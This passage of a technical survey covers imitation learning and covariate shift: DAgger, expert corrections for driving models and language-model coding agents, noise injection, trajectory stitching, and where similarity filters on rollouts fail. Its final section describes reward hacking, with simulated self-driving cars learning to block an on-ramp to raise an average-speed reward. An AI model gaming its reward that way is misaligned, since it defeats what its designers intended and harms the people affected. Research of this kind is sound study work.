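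The filter also makes the problem hard to notice, because the 60 accepted runs contain no failures. It rejects the ten runs that drifted and still succeeded, which are the only ones so far in which the learner recovered.

The rejected rollouts record what the learner did in unfamiliar states, and much of that was wrong. Keeping them wouldn't help much unless someone or something supplied better actions for those states.

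### DAgger asks the expert

The method that Ross and colleagues proposed in 2011, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), gets the better action from the expert:

1. Train a first policy on expert demonstrations.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the data collected so far, and train the next policy on the whole collection.
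5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for $N$ rounds, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

In DAgger's simplest form, the expert's answers are used only as labels, and the learner's own actions decide where the run goes. In the earlier hard-shoulder example, the cloned car kept driving straight once it reached the shoulder. DAgger's next round would therefore collect around 37 states from the shoulder for every 100 steps, each labelled "steer back".

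Early policies can waste the expert's time on states that later policies never reach. Ross and colleagues therefore let the expert take some of the actions, with a probability that shrinks each round. Letting the learner take every action after the first round often worked best. In the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, though, halving the expert's share of the actions each round did slightly better (an average distance of 3,030 against 2,980). They suggest that without the expert's help, Mario got stuck and a lot of the data came from the same spot.

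DAgger's guarantee builds on the linear bound $J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon'$, where $\varepsilon'$ is the learner's error rate on its own states and $u$ is the most that one mistake can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Lowering $\varepsilon'$ is awkward, because retraining changes the policy and so changes the states on which $\varepsilon'$ is measured. The proof gets around this by treating the rounds as a repeated game. In round $i$ the learner commits to a policy $\pi_i$, and then receives a loss function $\ell_i(\pi)$, the error of any policy $\pi$ on the states that $\pi_i$ visited. Training on all the data so far means choosing the policy with the lowest total loss over the past rounds. For strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped ones with a single lowest point), this strategy guarantees

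$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i)\;\le\;\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N,\qquad \varepsilon_N=\min_\pi\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)$$

where $\gamma_N$ shrinks roughly as $1/N$. Each term on the left is a policy's error on its own states. The best of the $N$ policies does at least as well as their average, so at least one of them has $\varepsilon'\le\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N$. Its extra cost is then at most $uT\varepsilon_N+uT\gamma_N$, and with a number of rounds on the order of $uT$ (ignoring logarithms), the second part stays constant. The rest grows linearly with the horizon as long as mistakes are repairable, so that $u$ stays small.

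The guarantee is weak if no single policy can handle both the expert's states and the drifted ones, because $\varepsilon_N$ then stays large. It also assumes convexity, which suits the simple linear models in the 2011 experiments but doesn't hold for modern neural networks.

In practice, far fewer rounds were enough. Ross and colleagues trained a steering policy for *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game with a track that floats in space, using one lap of about 1,000 labelled images per round. After 15 rounds, the kart never fell off the track. Cloning more human laps did not improve the policy, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. Cloning had the same problem in Mario, where the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the learner had no example of what to do when pressed up against one.

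The gain was smaller in a third task, where the learner read handwritten words letter by letter, with its previous guess as an extra input. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. Only a small part of the input depended on earlier guesses, so there was probably less drift to correct.

Labeling the learner's rollouts takes the expert's time. A human supplied about 20,000 labels over twenty rounds on one kart track, and a planning program with access to the game's internal state supplied about 100,000 for Mario.

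### Experts can also be wrong in drifted states

DAgger assumes that the expert can choose good actions wherever the learner ends up. Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026), in *RoG-DAgger*, tested this assumption for a common automatic expert in a driving simulator. They let SimLingo, a camera-based driving model, drive until it hit something, then went back to the moments before the collision and simulated the expert's plan from there. In about 30% of these states, the expert would have crashed too.

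The expert was a program that followed a fixed route and responded to danger mainly by braking. When it is too late to brake, the label "brake" trains the model on a response that doesn't work. Zhong and colleagues had the expert also consider paths shifted to one side, and sometimes other speeds, and kept only plans that avoided a collision in a short simulation. In some of their runs, the expert took over near the last moment when a correction was still possible. They also limited the expert's view to roughly what the model's camera captured, since a model can't learn to avoid a pedestrian only the expert can see.

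Together, these changes raised the uncorrected SimLingo model's success rate by 6.2 percentage points on one benchmark and from 55% to 66% on another with unfamiliar situations. They also doubled its driving score on a set of long routes from 22 to 44. On the first benchmark, the method did about as well as TakeVLA, an earlier correction method that also uses reinforcement learning.

A learned expert can do better than a fixed program if it has practised recovery. Da Col and colleagues trained such an expert by reinforcement learning in a simulator that doesn't render images. The expert lost points for collisions and for leaving the road, but its run continued, so it learned to recover. To label a state, they copy it into the expert's simulator, let the expert drive on from there, and use its path as the target. Their method, OPTED, scored higher than RoaD's recovery mode on two driving models.

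OPTED scored higher overall but led to more collisions than RoaD's recovery mode. TransFuser, one of the two models, caused collisions in 23.4% of scenes after OPTED and 17.1% after RoaD. The figures for the other model were 13.5% and 11.0%. OPTED's higher overall scores must therefore come from fewer failures of other kinds or more progress along the route. TransFuser's average distance between incidents was almost the same with both methods, at 0.43 and 0.42 kilometres.

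Not every drifted state is worth correcting. *Learning from Mistakes*, a 2026 paper on driving, points out that some drifted states are harder to recover from than others and that they can give noisy correction signals. For this or a similar reason, *Lao Siji* combines correction with a filter. Like DAgger, it adds new rollouts to the training data in every round, but it keeps only the states before the first infraction or, in some scenes, those within 4 metres of the logged path. Some of these states have no target path, so the model learns from them only through penalties, such as one for planning to pass within 30 centimetres of a road edge.

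### Corrections for language-model agents

A stronger language model can label every turn of a software agent's work, which a human can't easily do. Lauffer and colleagues measured a growing gap between student and expert agents, which led them to a variant of DAgger they call *on-policy expert corrections*. The student starts to fix a bug, and the expert model takes over at a turn drawn at random from the first 30 and finishes the fix. The expert receives the student's history in the expert's own format, with no indication that another model wrote it.

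Lauffer and colleagues keep only runs whose final code passes all the tests. They train the student only on the expert's turns and keep the student's turns as context. They also discard runs that repeat the same action three times in a row or read files 20 or more times in a row. The table gives the share of bugs that the 32-billion-parameter student fixed on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

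| Further training of the student | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected and 961 complete expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected and 2,000 complete expert runs | 40.0% |
| Corrected runs, also training on the student's turns | 31.8% |
| Corrected runs, without removing repetitive ones | 36.4% |

Training on fewer than 2,000 runs, half of them corrected, outperformed training on 3,000 complete expert runs by three percentage points, or 15 bugs. Also training on the student's own turns removed nearly all of this gain for the larger student, but made no difference for a smaller one with 7 billion parameters. The larger student benefited from seeing the drifted states but not from learning to repeat its own actions in them.

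The same experiments suggest that training on the ten lucky runs in the invented example could do harm. The larger student's performance fell sharply when it trained on complete runs of its own, even though all of them had passed the tests. A run can succeed despite many bad steps, and copying the whole run reinforces them. The gain from removing repetitive runs supports this explanation, since those runs had all passed the tests and made up only 3.6% of the larger student's corrected runs. Discarding data can therefore help, but this rule discards runs for repetition rather than for distance from the expert.

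Training on corrected runs also introduces a selection effect. The expert rescued 62.3% of the runs on the first set of problems but only 12% on a harder set. The rest were discarded, so the student saw no drifted states from which the expert failed to recover. Lauffer and colleagues also note that their method lacks DAgger's guarantee, because the training states come only partly from the student's behaviour and become outdated as it learns.

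*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original DAgger. At each turn, either the student or the teacher is chosen at random to act, and the teacher's probability of being chosen shrinks during training. The teacher also writes its own answer at every turn, whoever acts, and the student trains on all of these answers. In a second version, the student acts first and the teacher finishes, much as in Lauffer and colleagues' method, but the teacher still writes its own answers for the student's turns.

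The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a related 30-billion-parameter coding model. The results cover 466 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning from test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
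| Student first, then teacher | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixture | 27.3% | 29.8% |

In *on-policy distillation*, the student takes every action and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each token (word fragment). A weak student often goes wrong early, so the teacher ends up giving feedback on runs that have little chance of succeeding. The mixture avoids this by having the teacher act often at first. It also needs only the teacher's text, so the teacher could be a closed model that doesn't reveal its probabilities. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less informative because that method trained on only 293 problems, while the others had 2,338 available.

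In both versions of DAgger, the teacher labels every state, so the advantage of the turn-by-turn mixture must come from the states the runs pass through. Li and colleagues also measured how far the 4B student's token probabilities were from the teacher's on the student's own runs, using the average logarithm of the ratio between them. Under cloning, this average fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126, while under both versions of DAgger it stayed near 0.10. One would expect this rise if the cloned student had started reaching states that the teacher's runs don't cover.

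Their analysis of the remaining failures is weaker. They suggest that the main bottleneck is now how much text the model can handle, since 57.5% of the DAgger-trained agent's runs without a submission failed because they reached that limit. But only about ten of its runs, or 2.1%, ended without a submission.

### Noise makes the expert demonstrate recovery

When no expert is available to label rollouts, the original demonstrations can include recoveries. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to the expert's controls during the demonstration. In driving, for example, the noise moves the steering wheel, so the driver has to keep correcting the car, and the recording pairs each displaced position with the action the driver intended. ALVINN's shifted images served the same purpose, but DART doesn't need geometry to work out the right response.

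The noise should resemble the learner's mistakes. DART trains a policy on the demonstrations so far, measures how its actions differ from the expert's on held-out ones, and uses the result to set the size and direction of the noise:

$$\hat\Sigma=\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)^{\top}$$

If the policy's steering is typically off by 0.5 degrees, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. Because a policy makes larger errors once it drifts, the designer can increase the noise. Tripling the variance raises the standard deviation to 0.87 degrees.

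Laskey and colleagues prove that noise lowers an upper bound on the covariate shift. Without noise, the bound is infinite because a deterministic expert never takes the learner's wrong actions. Any Gaussian noise that affects all the controls makes the bound finite, so the theorem doesn't establish that the remaining shift is small.

The experiments are more convincing. On four simulated robots, DART matched DAgger's performance. With the humanoid, the noisy expert earned only 5% less reward than usual while collecting data, whereas DAgger's half-trained policies earned over 80% less. A real humanoid running those policies would have fallen many times. Laskey and colleagues also tested DART on a real robot that had to push food packages aside to reach a mustard bottle. Four people gave 40 demonstrations per method, the first ten without noise. The robot succeeded in 79% of trials with DART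 and 49% with plain cloning. Doubling the noise variance lowered success to 72%, perhaps because the noise made it harder for people to demonstrate well.

DART's noise averages zero and is drawn independently at each step, so it can't reproduce the errors of a policy that always pulls to the left. Without correction, 100 independent errors of 1 millimetre would typically add up to about 10 millimetres, while 100 errors in the same direction would add up to 100 millimetres. Noisy demonstrations may therefore miss the states that a consistent error leads to.

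### Recoveries hidden in failed runs

Failed or aimless runs can contain useful recoveries even if no whole run is worth copying. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Offline Imitation Learning Through State-level Trajectory Stitching*, search for these recoveries by working backwards. Suppose a car in one poor run moved from 90 centimetres off centre to 60, then to 20, before crashing much later. If 20 centimetres counts as an expert-like position, the search saves the state at 60 and the action that followed it. In the next pass, any state similar to that one also becomes a target, and the search saves the state before it. Pieces from different runs can thus form a path back to the demonstrations.

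The policy then clones the expert's data and the saved pairs, with less weight on pairs found in later passes. A similarity filter would reject the state at 90 centimetres because it is far from the expert, but this search keeps it because the action taken there led closer.

The method scored best on seven of 11 simulated tasks. It did poorly on the four-legged robot, scoring 54.4, compared with 98.7 for cloning all the data, good and bad. Wang and colleagues also tested it on a real robot arm, using 20 good demonstrations per task and poor runs that included about 100 failures. They report improvements of more than 23%.

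The search depends heavily on how it measures similarity. Wang and colleagues compare states using the internal representation of a network trained to predict what happens next. On a task where a simulated hand moves a ball, this representation scored 69.9, compared with 59.2 for one trained only to reconstruct states and 13.1 for the raw states. The search can't find a recovery that never occurred in the data.

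### Planning a way back

A robot can also work out a recovery while it is running. Cideron, Tabanpour and colleagues (2023), in *Get Back Here*, train a cloned policy and a *world model*, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. At each step, their method, POIR, simulates 4,000 short action sequences by adding noise to the cloned policy's choices. It scores each sequence by how close its predicted states $\hat s_h$ come to any state $s_e$ in the demonstrations $D_E$:

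$$R=-\sum_{h=1}^{5}\min_{s_e\in D_E}\lVert\hat s_h-s_e\rVert$$

The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. Two other versions replace the distance with the disagreement among several networks trained on the demonstrations.

The test used 200 human demonstrations for each of three simulated-arm tasks. When the arm had to put a can in a bin from its usual starting positions, POIR did about as well as an ensemble of cloned policies. When the starting positions were spread five times as widely, POIR's success rate was 20–30% higher than the ensemble's.

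POIR benefits from drifted rollouts, even though they are unlabeled. Demonstrations don't include the states from which the robot must return, so a world model trained only on them is likely to predict poorly there. Every drifted run records the effects of actions in those states, including wrong actions. Cideron and colleagues retrained the world model on such runs for up to 500,000 steps, and performance improved. A filter that discarded these runs would remove the data most useful to the planner.

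Like any nearest-state distance, the scoring rule doesn't account for the order of the task, so the planner gets a perfect score for returning to a state the expert visited much earlier, or for staying still in any state the expert visited. Generating the sequences from the cloned policy probably limits this problem, because that policy usually moves the task forward.

### Training drifted predictions against the log

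Yadav and colleagues take their training targets from the original recording, without an expert, a planner or a guided rollout. Their model predicts several paths, called *modes*, that a car might take over the next six seconds, and a probability for each. Training starts from a recorded position. The method picks the mode closest to what the human did, moves the car along it for two seconds, and has the model predict again from there. After two more seconds, the model predicts once more. Both new predictions are trained to match the rest of the human's recorded path, so the model learns to steer back to it.

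The table compares collision rates after ordinary open-loop training (first number) and after training with drifted predictions added (second number). In each test, the car followed its predicted path for the stated time before predicting again.

| Data set | 6 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 2.97%; 2.96% | 2.49%; 2.38% | 3.95%; 3.08% |
| DeepScenario | 2.23%; 1.90% | 1.75%; 1.33% | 4.46%; 2.92% |
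| Argoverse 2 | 1.64%; 1.69% | 1.98%; 1.87% | 2.84%; 2.35% |

At half-second intervals, collisions fell by 22%, 35% and 17%. The car also left the road less often, and on nuScenes the rate fell from 5.65% to 1.86%. These are the largest improvements because frequent prediction gives errors the most chances to compound. Both kinds of model still collided more at this interval than at longer ones, so the new training reduced the harm from frequent prediction but didn't remove it. The results at this interval are the most relevant because real cars have to update their plans often.

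The gains seem to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that unfiltered rollouts made traffic simulation much less realistic. Yadav and colleagues call their rollouts unguided, but they choose the mode closest to the log, which is a form of guidance. This keeps the car on the branch the human took, so the recorded path remains a sensible target. Zhang and colleagues' unfiltered rollouts lacked this guidance.

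The ordinary open-loop samples probably help too. Every training example still includes a prediction from the recorded position, and the model learns how likely each mode is only from this prediction. The drifted predictions affect the shape of the paths but can't directly distort the probabilities the model assigns to turning left and going straight. The rollouts are also short, with only two new predictions each, so the car has less time to drift.

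The two results are also closer than they appear, because the studies measured different things. In Zhang and colleagues' single-car experiment, unfiltered rollouts reduced collisions too, but they did not reduce how often the car left the road.

These explanations are plausible but untested. Yadav and colleagues report no version that omits the open-loop samples and none that follows a mode far from the log. They also tested a version that chose the closest mode again at every prediction, which brings the rollout nearer to steering. When predictions were half a second apart, this raised the error in the car's final position by 59% and collisions by 14%, but when they were two seconds apart, it reduced collisions from 2.38% to 1.92%. They attribute the larger errors to training one mode on mistakes that another mode made.

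On nuScenes, training the car to aim for the logged trajectory from drifted positions led to less excessive jerk (an abrupt change in acceleration) than open-loop training, even though it could have taught the car to lurch. The share of predictions with excessive jerk was 0.10%, compared with 0.44%, probably because the car drifted less and needed smaller corrections.

If the learning algorithm can trace a later error back through the car's movement, it can reduce that error by changing the earlier prediction so that the next position is easier to predict from. Yadav and colleagues suspect that the model then learns to avoid hard positions instead of recovering from them. Models trained this way collided least at exactly the prediction interval used in training. Models trained without tracing errors back, so that each prediction was adjusted only for its own error, handled shorter intervals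 better.

The other road users in all these tests follow their recorded paths, whatever the car does. Yadav and colleagues tried to make them react by predicting their movements as well, but the predicted cars mostly repeated the recordings. A recovery can therefore end in a collision that a real driver would have braked to avoid, or it may succeed only because the other driver never responded to the drift.

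## When does a similarity test reject good behaviour or accept bad behaviour?

A similarity filter can misclassify a rollout in two ways. A *wrong rejection* stops or discards good behaviour because it looks unlike the demonstrations, and a *wrong acceptance* lets bad behaviour through because it looks like them.

A stricter threshold reduces wrong acceptances and increases wrong rejections. But if a crash has a distance of 1 and a good drive has a distance of 5, every threshold that accepts the good drive also accepts the crash. The filter then needs a different measure or more information to separate the two.

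### A second route that no demonstration shows

Suppose a delivery robot has to get round a pillar in a wide corridor, and in every recording it passes on the left. The learner passes on the right, just as quickly and with just as much room. Beside the pillar, its path is two metres from the nearest demonstration, so a filter with a one-metre limit rejects it. A robot that has veered into a shop window is also two metres from the nearest demonstration, and the filter does not distinguish between the two.

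Goal-SAGAIL, the method Kuang, Manso and Vogiatzis (2025) present in *Goal-based Self-Adaptive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, adds successful rollouts on unfamiliar tasks to the expert data. Simulated robots move or turn an object to a target that changes from run to run. Part of their reward comes from a GAIL-style discriminator and depends on how closely their behaviour resembles a pool of expert runs. Only successful rollouts can join the pool. For each one, the method finds the expert run with the most similar task, meaning the smallest sum of the distance between starting positions and the distance between targets. If the sum is within a threshold, the rollout joins only if it earned more reward than that expert run. If the sum is above the threshold, no expert run is comparable and the rollout joins directly.

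"Far from every demonstration" therefore refers to the start and the target, not the path. A new route round the pillar between familiar endpoints would join the pool only if it earned more reward than the old one. The robot loses a point for every step it spends away from the target, so an equally quick route would earn the same reward and wouldn't join the pool, although the robot would still train on it as its own experience.

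The pushing and lifting tasks began with ten demonstrations and used a threshold of 0.02, or two centimetres if positions are in metres. Few rollouts can have matched a stored start and target that closely, so the rule probably accepted almost every success in these tasks.

The most realistic test used 200 human demonstrations, in which a person clumsily used a hand-tracking device to make a simulated robot hand turn a block. The block was at its target for only 24% of an average recording, compared with 85% for a well-trained reinforcement-learning agent, and most recordings showed short, easy turns. Two methods that kept these recordings as their only expert data learned faster for a while but ended up below reinforcement learning without demonstrations. Goal-SAGAIL also accepted new successes as expert data, so the poor demonstrations didn't limit its final performance. It learned faster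 throughout and matched reinforcement learning at the end, but didn't surpass it.

### An expert that the learner can beat

A distance measure also counts an improvement on the expert as a deviation. In *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) use the learner's own estimates of future reward to determine how closely it follows the expert. Their method, DIIQN, builds on the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard algorithm that learns $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$.

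DIIQN looks for an expert state close to the learner's current one. If there is none, the learner simply trains on its own experience, so being far from the expert carries no penalty. If there is one, the expert's action $a_e$ competes with the learner's action $a$, and the expert's step gets the training weight

$$\min\left\{w\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[Q(s_e,a_e)-Q(s_e,a)]\big),\;c\right\}$$

while the learner's step gets the rest. Here $s_e$ is the expert's state, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply it does so. The factor $w$ rises from 0 to 1 as the learner trains around that state. The recordings contain only states, so the method has to infer the expert's actions, and $c$ is its confidence in that inference. With $\beta=w=c=1$, an expert action worth 12 against a learner's action worth 10 gets a weight of 0.88. If the values are the other way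 round, it gets 0.12.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis report returns up to 130% higher than those of DQN, which had no expert data. They also report consistently better results than earlier imitation methods that cannot exceed the expert. Their method needs a task reward, because without one there are no values to compare.

### When the learner can't follow the expert's path

A learner with weaker motors than the expert's may be unable to reproduce a demonstration however well it learns. Yeh, Nan and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Action-Constrained Imitation Learning* with a simulated maze where the expert's controls range from −1 to 1 and the learner's only from −0.1 to 0.1. The usual remedy replaces each out-of-range action with the nearest permitted one, but the learner then turns too late and leaves the expert's path. It could have stayed on the path by going more slowly.

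Their method, DTWIL, plans a slower version of each demonstration and then clones that:

1. Place the learner at the start of a demonstration and set a progress marker to the first demonstrated state.
2. Sample many short sequences of permitted actions, and predict the resulting states with a learned model.
3. Choose the sequence whose states have the lowest DTW distance to the next stretch of the demonstration, and carry out its first action.
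4. Advance the marker only if DTW matches the learner's new state to the next demonstrated state, then plan again.

Dynamic time warping ignores differences in tempo, which helps when the robot's controls are capped. When the planner used a step-by-step distance instead, the hopping robot's return fell from 2,845 to 1,054.

The table shows average returns. Every method that practises does so for 50,000 steps. The middle column gives the highest return among eight other imitation methods on each task. Yeh and colleagues report results for plain cloning on only four tasks.

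| Task and limit | Plain cloning | Best of eight others | DTWIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, capped controls | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Maze, capped power | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Hopper, capped controls | 2,205 | 1,485 | 2,845 |
| Hopper, capped power | 1,234 | 1,553 | 2,874 |
| HalfCheetah, capped controls | – | 1,222 | 2,669 |
| HalfCheetah, capped power | – | 2,666 | 2,637 |
| Table wiping, capped controls | – | 61 | 61 |
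| Table wiping, joint cap on several controls | – | 91 | 70 |

DTWIL clearly wins four of the eight comparisons and clearly loses one. Part of its lead comes from the short practice time, since some other methods learned good policies on several tasks when they had ten times as many steps. Its Hopper result also depended on mixing a small share of the expert's actions into the plans. Without them, the return was about 890, worse than plain cloning.

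In the same experiments, the runs closest to the expert were not always the best. DTWIL's runs had the lowest DTW distance to the expert on all eight tasks, including the three where another method scored higher. In the second wiping task, DTWIL scored 70 at an average distance of 9.6, while another method scored 91 at 22.9. In the maze with capped controls, the most successful of the eight other methods was also the furthest from the expert, with a return of 0.45 at a distance of 16.0. The least successful had a return of 0.07 at a distance of 7.3. A filter with a limit of 10 would tend to keep the least successful method's runs and reject the most successful method's.

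There also has to be a substitute path. When Yeh and colleagues tightened the power cap on HalfCheetah from 10 to 7, DTWIL's return fell from 2,637 to 1,408.

A learner that can't stay near the expert's path may still be able to rejoin it. For example, if an expert on a grid moves from (0,0) through (1,0) to (2,0), a learner that can only move diagonally can't reach (1,0), but it can reach (2,0) through (1,1). An extension of DIIQN looks for such *bridges* by searching a limited number of steps ahead in the learner's past experience and the expert's recording for a state that both reach. It then trains the learner on the first step of the shortest bridge it has found. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis report that the extension learned up to 64% faster than the methods they compared it with.

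### Crashes at a small distance

Wrongly accepting a rollout is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, and it can happen when the distance to the expert is very small. In an invented example, a human driver passes a parked lorry with 20 centimetres to spare during a one-minute recording of 600 steps. The learner drives the same line, except that for ten steps beside the lorry it is 25 centimetres closer and scrapes the lorry's side. The DTW distance is $10\times 25=250$ centimetres, or about 0.4 centimetres per step. Another learner stays 10 centimetres further from the lorry's side of the road for the whole minute and hits nothing. Its average distance is 10 centimetres per step, so by this measure the crash is 24 times closer to the expert.

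Using the largest gap instead of the average ranks these two drives correctly, with 25 centimetres for the one that hit the lorry and 10 for the other. But it would rate a driver who gave the lorry an extra 30 centimetres of room as worse than the one who hit it. The lorry's position determines which deviations are harmful, but the distance between two paths doesn't take it into account. If the lorry parked after the human's drive was recorded, an exact copy of the human's path would have a distance of zero and could still end in a crash.

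Irrelevant dimensions can also hide a crash. Suppose the state contains the car's offset in metres and its engine speed in revolutions per minute. A car in a ditch two metres from the expert's position, with its engine at the expert's speed, is at a distance of 2 from the expert's state, while a well-centred car whose engine turns 50 revolutions per minute faster is at a distance of 50.

Yeh and colleagues tested DTWIL without its usual step of dividing each dimension by the expert's range. The hopping robot's return fell from 2,845 to 281, and HalfCheetah's from 2,669 to 1,894. Their planner used the distance to choose actions, but a filter that skipped this step would rank rollouts by the same distorted distances. Rescaling gives every dimension equal influence, even if some matter more than others. Harmless differences of 0.1 in 25 dimensions give a Euclidean distance of 0.5, the same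 as a difference of 0.5 in one crucial dimension.

### Demonstrations recorded under hidden conditions

Rollouts can match the demonstrations perfectly and still all be wrong if the expert was responding to something the recordings omit. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) analyse this case in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner can observe the missing condition when it acts, but it doesn't know what the condition was in any given recording.

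The paper's smallest example has one decision between two destinations. In a concrete version, a robot takes each parcel to bay B or bay C according to its label, but the recordings don't show the labels. Half the parcels go to each bay. A learner that reads every label the wrong way round also takes half to each bay. Each of its runs is identical to some demonstration, even though every parcel ends up in the wrong bay.

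Comparing overall proportions doesn't expose the error if the mix of labels may have changed. Suppose 70% of the recorded parcels went to bay B. Perhaps 70% were labelled B and the expert followed the labels, or perhaps 30% were labelled B and the job was to do the opposite. The recordings fit both explanations. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that there are two policies the recordings can't distinguish whenever the hidden condition has no effect on how states change and has at least as many possible values as there are actions. Each policy is the best possible under one reward and the worst possible under another.

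A hidden condition is harmless if it affects how states change but not the reward, and if the recordings cover every condition the learner will meet. In that case, a policy that matches the expert's behaviour overall is optimal. Tennenholtz and colleagues confirmed this on a grid of four rooms where the recordings omitted the positions of the walls.

Tennenholtz and colleagues also tested the harmful case in a simulated recommender system, using 100 expert recordings that left out the users' characteristics. When the new users resembled the recorded ones, imitation reached the optimal score. As the mix of users shifted towards the mirror image of the recorded mix, the score fell to the worst possible level, even though the learner still appeared to be imitating the expert successfully. They chose an extreme shift to test the theory and don't present it as realistic.

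A written instruction is also a condition, and a filter that compares only paths ignores it. *SAFECAST* tested a robot policy called π₀ by telling it not to do the task it had been doing. Its success rate dropped from the 90% range to the 50% range, so it presumably still did the forbidden task about half the time. Many of those runs would have looked just like good demonstrations.

### Judging an action by where it leads

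Some methods judge an action by where it leads instead of by how closely it resembles the expert's actions. In *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning*, Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024) keep an action from a poor recording if it led back to a state that the expert visited, even if the expert never did anything like it. For example, this test would accept steering a car back from the hard shoulder into the expert's lane, although the expert never drove on the shoulder or turned the wheel that far.

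Their method, ILID, trains a discriminator on states alone. When it finds an expert-like state in a poor recording, it saves the $K$ states and actions that came before. The policy then clones the expert's data and the saved actions, but ignores a saved action if the expert visited the same state, so that it doesn't conflict with the expert's action. This resembles the backward search by Wang and colleagues, except that ILID takes each piece from a single recording instead of joining pieces from several.

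Yue and colleagues compared ILID with two methods that weight recorded actions by their similarity to the expert's. Each task had 1,000 poor runs but little expert data, with a single expert run for the walking robots and the ant maze. An expert would score 100.

| Task | Better of the two similarity methods | ILID |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 27.1 | 62.7 |
| Hopper | 78.3 | 68.9 |
| Robot hand with hammer | 14.6 | 51.0 |
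| Small ant maze | 22.0 | 72.3 |
| Lifting an object, from images | 56.9 | 90.4 |

ILID scored highest on 20 of 21 tasks, all except Hopper. Using all the poor data instead of the saved actions made the results worse, so the selection helped, not just the extra data. For deterministic systems, Yue and colleagues also bound the loss on runs that start in an unfamiliar state with a recorded one-step route back. This bound doesn't grow with the horizon if the expert does about equally well from every starting state.

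These experiments tested the rule only on fixed recordings, not on a learner's own rollouts. The rule also needs poor runs that reach some of the expert's states, and there may be none if only an expert can reach those states. It can also accept bad behaviour. When a car clips a cyclist and then returns to its lane, it is back in an expert state, so ILID would keep the actions that caused the collision if they fall within the last $K$ steps before the return.

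### Rejecting rollouts for being too similar

Whether similarity is desirable depends on what the data are for. *SAFECAST* (August 2026) trains a failure detector and leaves the robot's policy unchanged. The detector reads the policy's internal activations and estimates the risk that the current run will fail. Many near-copies of the same smooth grasp would teach it little, so the researchers add distracting objects or reword the instruction, run the policy again, and use a DTW threshold to keep only rollouts that differ enough from those they already have.

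One filtering method compares each new rollout only with earlier ones that had the same outcome, so it keeps a failed grasp even if the hand moved almost exactly as in a successful one. These pairs are especially valuable for a detector, but a filter that compared only the hand's path would treat the two grasps as the same.

In simulation, the full method raised the detector's F1 score, which accounts for both missed failures and false alarms, from 0.713 to 0.753 for one policy and from 0.859 to 0.873 for another. The published comparisons don't include a version without the similarity filter, so the gains may come entirely from the altered scenes and instructions.

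### What an outcome check adds and costs

Most of these errors disappear if the filter also uses the outcome of each run. It can then keep a successful trip round the right of the pillar and reject the runs with the scraped lorry and the misdelivered parcels. Tennenholtz and colleagues show that outcome information also makes confounded recordings useful again. Once the learner receives a task reward, their algorithm can reweight the recordings to suit the conditions the learner meets, and they prove that the algorithm converges to an optimal policy. In four simulated care tasks, such as feeding and dressing a patient, learners with a reward did better with the confounded recordings than without them, even before reweighting.

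Checking for success requires a definition of success and a way to detect it. In Goal-SAGAIL, the simulator does this automatically by comparing the object's position with the target. A real robot needs a sensor, a trained classifier or a person, and at one minute per rollout, a person would need almost 17 hours to check 1,000 rollouts. The definition also has to cover harm along the way, because a check that only tests whether a car arrived will pass a car that hit a lorry on the way.

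A person can use distance to choose which rollouts to check, which reduces the work. Checking only the distant ones recovers good behaviour that the filter would have rejected, but it doesn't find bad behaviour that the filter accepted. Finding that requires checking a random sample of the accepted rollouts. If a person checks 300 of them and finds no failures, the failure rate among accepted rollouts is below 1% with about 95% confidence, since $0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$. If one accepted rollout in a thousand ends in a crash, a sample of 300 would usually contain no crashes.

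The outcome also comes too late to stop a run in progress. A filter like DEFENDER has to act before the crash, using only distance or some other prediction. And a successful outcome doesn't mean every step leading to it was good, as Lauffer and colleagues' results with software agents showed.

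## Does staying close to a trusted policy keep an agent safe?

An outcome check works only if the programmer has defined success correctly, and a capable learner tends to find the gaps in the definition. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars are meant to shorten everyone's journey but are rewarded for the average speed of all vehicles. The cars learn to block an on-ramp, which raises the average speed by letting motorway traffic flow freely but leaves the drivers on the ramp stuck. This is called *reward hacking*, when a learner scores well on the stated reward without doing what the designer wanted.

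Human drivers almost never park on an on-ramp. Higher speeds go with shorter journeys except in situations that don't arise in ordinary driving. An agent that has to stay close to ordinary driving therefore has less room to exploit the flaw in the reward, even if nobody has noticed it.

### What KL regularisation compares

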